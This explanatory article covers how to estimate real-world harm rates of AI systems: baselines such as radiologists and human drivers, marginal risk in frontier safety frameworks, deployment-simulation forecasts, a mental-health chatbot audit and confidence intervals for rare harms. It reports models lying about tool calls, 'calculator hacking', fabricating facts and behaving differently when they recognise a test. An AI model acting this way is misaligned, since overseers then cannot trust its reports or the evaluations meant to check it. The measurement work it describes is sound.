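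A regulator who wants to know the chatbot's effect on the public needs to know what its users would otherwise have done. If 60% would have searched the web, 30% would have had no help and 10% would have asked a pharmacist, the baseline is 0.6 × 25 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 = 30.5 harms per 1,000 users. The chatbot then prevents 10.5 harms per 1,000 users, provided that the three groups are otherwise alike. It still raises the risk for the people it draws away from pharmacists.

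*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of whether AI could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack typically compare a model's output with what people can find by searching the web. It suggests that other available models may be a more useful comparator for judging a particular release. A comparison with search alone will become less realistic as people switch from search engines to chatbots.

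Sometimes nobody knows the risk of the existing process either. *MARIA* (2025) proposes a method for organisations that want to replace a process with AI. Because outcomes may be delayed, expensive to check or impossible to know, it recommends comparing the AI system with the existing process on qualities such as predictability and capability, without estimating the absolute risk of either. This may be enough to choose between them, but estimating the number of additional harms requires data on outcomes.

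### Breast screening with and without AI

A randomised trial measures the comparator directly. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

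There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened by two radiologists without it. The first figure is one interval cancer per 645 women, which could be mistaken for the AI's failure rate if reported alone. Most of those cancers would also have occurred with two radiologists. With AI, there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, or one fewer for about every 4,800 screened.

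The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Applied to the baseline of 1.76, that interval runs from about 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.3 more, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevents them. The researchers designed the trial to answer an easier question, which was whether AI raises the rate by more than 20%, or about 0.35 per 1,000. The interval rules that out, because its upper limit is an 18% increase. A health service might accept a similar cancer rate, because AI also reduced the image-reading workload by 44.2%.

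AI looks better when the outcome is the number of cancers detected at screening. Radiologists working with it found 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. That is 1.4 more detections per 1,000, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to appear within two years, or might never have caused symptoms. A report that counted every additional detection as a harm avoided would probably exaggerate the benefit.

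The result is also specific to the trial's comparator. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares this trial with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in the other it assisted a single radiologist in Korea's national programme, where detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The reviewers calculated a combined ratio for the three studies but advised readers not to use it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. A clinic where one radiologist reads each image can't assume it would get the Swedish result.

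### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has no control group, so it estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its safety website reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That rate is 82% lower, which works out to one injury crash avoided about every 320,000 miles, or 841 in total. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates per million miles were 0.01 for Waymo and an estimated 0.21 for human drivers.

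Those averages combine cities with very different human baselines. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles is similar in Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Replacing a million human-driven miles with Waymo miles therefore avoids about 1.4 injury crashes in Phoenix and 6 in San Francisco.

The human rate includes several adjustments. Waymo must report to the federal road safety agency every crash with an alleged injury, while the human data come from police reports. The agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56. The reduction would still be 74%, but the number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510, so the correction affects the absolute number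 much more than the percentage. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location, so a national estimate may not fit its cities. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on that measure than they are.

Waymo also excludes freeways from the human data and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The aim is to avoid comparing a taxi in a busy centre with a commuter in a quiet suburb. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo says it can't adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see another limit, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison can't support a claim about country roads or snow.

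The gap between human and Waymo crash rates also depends on the type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covers Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. The human rate was nearly seven times Waymo's for crashes with a reported injury, but only about twice Waymo's for all police-reported crashes.

The answer also depends on which human drivers are used as the comparator. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in its cities, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, because it wants to measure its effect on current road safety. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder comparator. Waymo has modelled how such a driver would respond to hazards, but nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The insurer Swiss Re has compared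 Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the newest cars, which have better safety features. Taxi drivers might be the closest match, but Waymo says no public source gives their crashes and mileage in enough detail.

Comparing crash rates per mile assumes that each driverless mile replaces one driven by a person. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, and taxis drive empty between customers. At current rates, Waymo's cars could drive more than five miles for each human mile they replace before the total number of injury crashes rose. If a chatbot were only slightly safer than the alternative, a small increase in use could cancel the benefit. This is a realistic concern because people ask chatbots questions they would never have taken to a doctor.

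### Marginal risk in frontier safety frameworks

The developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks saying which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply. Many frameworks refer to marginal risk, which is a risk difference, the risk with the model minus the risk under some baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially useful for dangers where a model is more effective than existing tools.

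*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, not as a percentage of the baseline. It also distinguishes risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, which may have no baseline to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of an attack without language models and then the increase when attackers have them. It notes that scenarios where people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. Without AI the risk would be zero, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

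For risks that already existed, developers can use two kinds of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, from a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. This matters because a model that helps an attacker much more than a search engine does may help almost no more than a similar model a rival has just released.

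*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do this only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase. It also said it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify a release.

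### Baselines that drift upward

The main worry about using other AI models as a baseline is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 1 in 1,000 before AI, and each new model raises the risk at the time of its release by 10%. After eight releases the risk is 2.14 in 1,000. Each company can truthfully report a 10% increase, even though the total increase is 114%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns of this kind of exponential growth. Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and add that standards could also fall suddenly if one careless release led several companies to relax their safeguards at once.

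Anthropic and OpenAI have replied, in effect, that a company controls only its own models. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already available, keeping strict safeguards on another model may have major drawbacks and prevent little harm. This argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use the least protected model, and especially if that model's weights are available for download, since nobody can recall the copies.

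Williams and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't work for accidents, because accidents increase with the number of users. If a chatbot with 100 million users gives seriously harmful health advice to 1 in a million of them each year, it harms 100 people. If its developer relaxes the safeguards to match a rival that harms 1 in 100,000, the number rises to 1,000, and the additional 900 people are harmed regardless of the rival's record.

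Even for misuse, a company would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Companies keep some safeguards secret and struggle to evaluate even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, so adding the second could increase the risk.

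A developer's marginal risk can be small even when it and several others each pose a large risk. In a discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, one commenter argued that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply gave the example of three developers that each pose an independent 80% risk. By the at-least-one formula, the chance of disaster is 96% with two of them and 99.2% with all three. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, although it would pose an 80% risk on its own. Each developer could make the same calculation and conclude that stopping would achieve little, even though the risk would fall from 99.2% to zero if all three stopped.

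That example is extreme, but it shows why a small marginal risk can't establish that a situation is safe. Marginal risk can still help a company deciding on one release while its rivals carry on regardless. A regulator can set rules for all companies, so it needs the total increase in risk since before AI. Companies could serve both purposes by reporting risk relative to a fixed date and to the models available now, but many haven't measured either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most current evaluations of downloadable models still make no systematic comparison with existing tools and proprietary models. It adds that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because users can later retrain a downloaded model and weaken its safeguards.

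## Do test results predict how often failures occur in real use?

Comparing a model with doctors, search engines or rival models requires the model's own harm rate, which usually comes from a test. Unlike most users, testers look for prompts that are likely to produce harmful answers, because ordinary requests would yield thousands of harmless answers and little else.

OpenAI's published figures show how far apart failure rates in testing and in real use can be. One of the company's pre-release tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.4's results on this test next to its failure rates in ChatGPT conversations after its release in March 2026.

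| Category | Failures per 100,000 difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110 | 61 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39 | 146 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63 | 331 |
| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 14 | about 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11 | none |

A billion responses would include 57 million hateful ones at the test rate, but 390,000 at the rate in real use. Dividing every test rate by the same factor wouldn't correct the difference, because the factor is 61 for sexual content and about 1,200 for graphic violence. No factor could work for non-violent wrongdoing (helping with illegal acts that involve no violence), because GPT-5.4 failed on none of the difficult prompts but on about 1 in 9,000 real ones.

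OpenAI warns against reading its test results as real-world rates, but some researchers multiply test rates by traffic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a failure rate from 90 prompts, each run 100 times per model, and multiplies it by the expected number of queries. This calculation would be correct for a service whose users sent only those 90 prompts, in equal numbers. Running each prompt 100 times gives a more precise failure rate for that prompt but doesn't measure how often people send similar prompts.

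### Weighting each type of prompt by its share of traffic

A test rate is an average over whatever mix of prompts the testers chose. To estimate the rate in real use, an analyst can sort prompts into types, measure the harm rate within each type, and average those rates again using each type's share of real traffic:

harm rate in real use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here w is a type's share of traffic, r is the harm rate within that type, and k is the number of types. Pollsters make the same correction when too many pensioners answer a survey.

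Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts, of which 500 are attempts to get around its safeguards, 400 are medical questions and 100 are ordinary requests. Real users send a very different mix.

| Type of prompt | Share of test | Share of traffic | Harm rate within type | Harmful responses per million in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 10% | 98.9% | 0.01% | 99 |
| Medical questions | 40% | 1% | 1% | 100 |
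| Attempts to get around safeguards | 50% | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |

The test rate is 0.1 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.4%. The rate in real use is 0.989 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1% + 0.001 × 10% = 0.03%. A million responses would include 54,000 harmful ones at the test rate, but 299 at the rate in real use. Ordinary requests account for a third of the 299, although each is a thousand times less likely than an attack to produce a harmful response.

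When a test is dominated by attacks, its failure rate can move in the opposite direction from the rate in real use. If an update halves the failure rate on attacks to 5% but doubles it on ordinary requests to 0.02%, the test rate falls from 5.4% to 2.9%, while harmful responses in real use rise from 299 to 348 per million. The two rates also moved in opposite directions in OpenAI's results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use.

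The formula works only if the types cover all traffic and the tested prompts within each type resemble the ones users send. Challenging Prompts don't meet the second condition, because OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models had failed on. Multiplying the 5.7% failure rate for hate by the share of traffic that touches on hate would probably still overestimate how often these failures occur in real use. Yu and colleagues' estimate for self-harm prompts has the same weakness, because it relies on a benchmark's failure rate.

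Common but low-risk requests cause a different problem. At a harm rate of 0.01%, the 100 ordinary requests in the example have a 99% chance of producing no failures. A developer who then entered a rate of zero for ordinary requests would underestimate the total by a third.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer with access to real conversations doesn't need to define types or guess their shares. In a large random sample of conversations, each type of prompt appears about as often as it does in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built a forecasting method on this idea and call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

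1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader model and use it to measure the share of replies that fail in each category. Freeze these shares as the forecast.
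5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure, including disallowed content, such as harassment, and forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. Software had removed identifying details from the conversations, which all came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents, outside software that uses the models, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those.

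Only the GPT-5.4 results were genuine forecasts, because the researchers applied the method to the earlier models after the fact. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April 2026, several weeks after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but these final forecasts still came too late to help a developer decide whether to release the model.

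The same grader produced the forecasts and the outcomes. An accurate forecast shows that the simulation can predict what the grader will label as a failure in real use. It doesn't show that the labels are right, or how many of the labeled responses hurt anyone.

### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers first tested how well the simulation predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. They could compare it with Challenging Prompts for nine categories of disallowed content. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), about what random guessing would achieve.

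Three of the six errors from Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so the test showed no change each time. Without that category, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10, a gap that could easily be luck. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right on 84% of the large changes.

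To calculate an expected count, a developer needs the size of the rate as well as its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. That is close enough for many decisions and far better than a 146-fold error.

The forecast and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 per 100,000 is as large as the step from 10 to 100. A high correlation on this scale mostly means that the simulation separates rare failures from common ones. Forecasts that were all ten times too low would still have a perfect correlation of 1, so this isn't a strict test of accuracy. It also doesn't show that the simulation adds much to what a developer already knows. For GPT-5.4 alone, the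 published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2.

That assumption was hard to improve on. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories and showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

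| Category | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful when rates changed a lot. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, such as lying about tools, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is encouraging, since developers most need warning about large changes. But nobody knows which categories will change that much before a release.

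The researchers also tried to convert Challenging Prompts results into real rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the test results and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. The simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than this prediction in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The conversion was especially inaccurate for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had passed every difficult prompt. The predicted rate was 0.7 failures per 100,000, and the real rate was 11.4.

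The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over a billion responses, that is 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. This behaviour is unlikely to injure anyone, but an error of the same size in a forecast of dangerous medical advice would be very serious. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

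Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in the third step can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found it. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

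A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's prompts have changed since the old conversations. The researchers separated these two errors by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on users' real conversations with it.

Suppose the simulation gives 20 failures per 100,000 on the old conversations and 30 on the new ones, while the real rate is 60. The model and the simulation are the same in both runs, so the difference between 20 and 30 must come from the prompts. This is the prompt-shift error. The prompts are the same in the second run and in real use, so the difference between 30 and 60 must come from the simulation, and this is the environment error. The two multiply:

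forecast ÷ real rate = (20 ÷ 30) × (30 ÷ 60) = 1/3

The errors can also cancel. If the old conversations had given 60, the forecast would have been exactly right even though each part was off by a factor of two. So a good forecast in one category doesn't guarantee that the method works.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers find this reassuring because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. They suspect the simulation's errors came mainly from the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's own. They have since fixed this.

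The prompt-shift error may not stay small, though. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart, and people used them in similar ways. A model with quite new abilities would attract requests that are rare in old conversations, and the researchers say their results are not evidence about that situation. Failure rates for the same model also varied from week to week, often by more than they differed between successive models. Changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of that variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

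Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the result of each depends on files and websites that have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage being forecast. The researchers therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

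To check realism, the researchers asked another model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With these additions, simulated failure rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to those in the staff's real coding tasks.

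OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 0.056% of responses in real use would break the company's harassment policy, before any safeguards outside the model take effect. On the card's difficult harassment prompts, the model failed 17.8% of the time, a rate more than 300 times higher. OpenAI says its forecasts sometimes have significant biases. The difficult prompts were also flawed, because the model's 13.2% failure rate for hate came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI allows.

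### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Regulators and academics can't sample ChatGPT conversations at random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. The team used each of three newer models to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

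Estimates based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for estimates based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Estimates based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models had the lower real failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a surprisingly good result for conversations two or three years old. It would probably be enough to tell a failure that happens once in a thousand responses from one that happens once in a hundred thousand, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

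Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little of the work in which those failures occur. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting.

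Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This matters for failures that depend on intent, such as stating something as fact after reasoning that it may be false. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

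All of these checks compare WildChat with ChatGPT traffic, and WildChat's conversations were with older OpenAI models. Nobody outside Anthropic and Google knows how well WildChat predicts failure rates for Claude or Gemini. Those companies could find out by running the same comparison on their own traffic.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test can contain the right mix of prompts and still give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional tests. Many of the conventional tests seem to have been recognisable from their formatting, for instance when a prompt looked like an exam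 question.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its behaviour. They found such statements in 26.8% of samples from a set of tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of the model), compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

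If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, the measured harm rate will be too low. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time when it doesn't. It recognises 80% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests. The reweighting formula then gives:

rate in the test = 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

rate in real use = 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.96%

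The real rate is more than three times the measured one, even if the prompts are otherwise identical.

Anthropic found evidence of this kind of bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that they associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

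The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. For example, an agent that thinks it is being graded on finishing the job might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

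These findings rule out a standard correction for test recognition, because even the direction of the correction needed varies. Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't show how often it recognises a test. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention them less.

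For chatbots, replaying real conversations avoids most of the problem of models recognizing a test, because the prompts came from users. It is less certain to work for long tasks, where an odd response from a simulated tool could reveal that the task is a test. OpenAI paused its internal use of one long-running model after incidents during real work, then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It concluded that a useful test should match the mix and length of real tasks.

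### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

After a release, researchers can also look for failures in real conversations instead of forecasting them. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues did this in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health support chatbot. They ran Ash through four published safety tests and then audited 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

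Reported failure rates on the tests about suicide and self-injury were as high as 11.27%. In three of the audited conversations (0.015%), a user mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources, such as a hotline number. There were no such cases involving suicide. The highest test rate is about 750 times the audit rate, but that ratio doesn't show how much the tests exaggerate the danger, because the two rates measure different things.

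The 11.27% is the share of Ash's responses that were direct answers when it was asked 30 questions related to suicide, 100 times each. A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, since the questions include how many people in the United States die by suicide each year and what the best online resources are for someone with suicidal thoughts. Only one of Ash's roughly 338 direct answers was to any of the 11 questions that clinicians had rated as high or very high risk.

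Another test comes closer to measuring harm. It includes ten prompts that ask for dangerous material about suicide and self-injury, and a grader judged 4 of Ash's 1,000 responses to them harmful (0.4%). When the researchers followed up by saying the material was for a presentation, the rate rose to 10%.

Even these rates aren't comparable with the audit's. Every prompt in the test concerned suicide or self-injury, while only 4% of the real conversations showed possible signs of either. The test covered only the conversational model, but in real use a separate classifier also monitors users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources. The audit also counted only missing crisis resources, so a conversation in which Ash gave a hotline number along with dangerous advice would have passed.

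The audit could have missed some failures of the kind it counted. A grader model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-injury. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the others and found a real risk in 80, all but 3 of which contained crisis resources. Nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the grader hadn't flagged, so Stamatis and colleagues call their result a lower bound. They also tightened the rule for review, from at least one flag in four readings for the 10,000 conversations from September 2025 to at least three for the 10,000 from December. All three failures come from September, perhaps partly because the December rule was stricter.

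The failure rate also depends on which conversations are counted. The same three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of those the grader flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 risky conversations the classifier missed. The 3.75% rate is closest to the test conditions, because in those conversations the model had to respond without help from the banner. But it covers only cases subtle enough to get past the classifier, and it still counts missing crisis resources rather than harmful answers.

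Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which benefits if readers believe its product fails less often in real use than in tests. They describe the three failures as edge cases. In one, the only sign of risk was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. That description may be fair. Independent psychologists could check the overall result by reading a random sample of the conversations that the grader didn't flag, which would replace the lower bound with an estimate.

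## How wide is the uncertainty, and what follows when a test finds no harm?

The audit of Ash found three failures in 20,000 conversations. Another 20,000 conversations with the same chatbot might easily have contained one failure, or five, because counts of rare events depend heavily on luck. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a sample. If researchers calculated a 95% interval from each of many samples, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. For rare harms, intervals calculated with the most common method contain it much less often.

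### Four intervals for a single rate

Suppose a grader finds x harmful responses among n, so the measured harm rate is p = x/n. The Wald interval, which most people learn first, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary from sample to sample. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the middle.

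The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it works backwards from each possible true rate and keeps those that would make the measured rate unsurprising:

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(1 − x/n) + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, does not use the bell curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which the chance of seeing x or fewer harmful responses is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the true rate at which the chance of seeing x or more is 2.5%.

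The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts with a weak prior for the harm rate, Beta(½, ½). After x harmful responses in n tested, the posterior is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval is the middle 95% of this posterior.

The table shows all four intervals for the Ash audit and for a test of 1,000 responses that finds no harm. The last column shows how often each interval would contain a true rate of 1 in 1,000 in a test of 1,000 responses.

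| Method | 3 in 20,000, per million | 0 in 1,000, per million | Contains a true rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −20 to 320 | 0 to 0 | 63% |
| Wilson | 51 to 441 | 0 to 3,830 | 92% |
| Exact | 31 to 438 | 0 to 3,680 | 98% |
| Jeffreys | 42 to 400 | 0 to 2,510 | 98% |

The Wald interval fails in both examples. A rate of −20 per million is impossible, and an interval of 0 to 0 would mean that 1,000 harmless responses prove the system will never cause harm. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of finding no harm, and whenever that happens, the Wald interval excludes the true rate.

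In simulated language model evaluations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is larger for safety tests, because the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the Wald interval is least reliable near the ends of that range, where the rates of rare harms lie.

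Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one and consider the exact interval too wide. That is sensible for accuracy scores, but the case for the exact interval is stronger when a harm is rare, because an interval that is slightly too wide overstates the possible harm rather than understating it. Bayesian intervals also depend on their starting assumption when there are few events. Bowyer and colleagues assume that every rate is equally likely, which puts the upper limit for 0 events in 1,000 responses at about 3,680 per million. The Jeffreys interval, which uses a different starting assumption, gives an upper limit a third lower from the same data.

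The Jeffreys assumption is also useful for forecasts. When Williams and colleagues at OpenAI simulated the release of a new model, they estimated each failure rate as (x + ½) ÷ (n + 1), so a category with no failures in 100,000 simulated responses gets a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000. Under their scoring rule, a forecast of zero would have had infinite error if a single failure had turned up later.

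### When a test finds no harm

There is a shortcut for a test with no harmful responses, known as the rule of three. If each response has probability p of being harmful, the chance that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

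p ≈ 3/n

Zero harms in 1,000 responses therefore give an upper limit of about 3 per 1,000, or 3,000 harmful responses over a million interactions. The exact interval in the table has a higher upper limit, 3.7 per 1,000, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end, which is reasonable when the lower limit can only be zero.

The 3,000 is an upper limit at this level of confidence, and the real number may be far lower. Anyone who needs a single expected count has to add an assumption. The Jeffreys estimate gives about 500 harmful responses in the million, and the estimate that assumes all rates were equally likely before the test gives about 1,000. We can't tell from the test result which estimate is closer to the real number.

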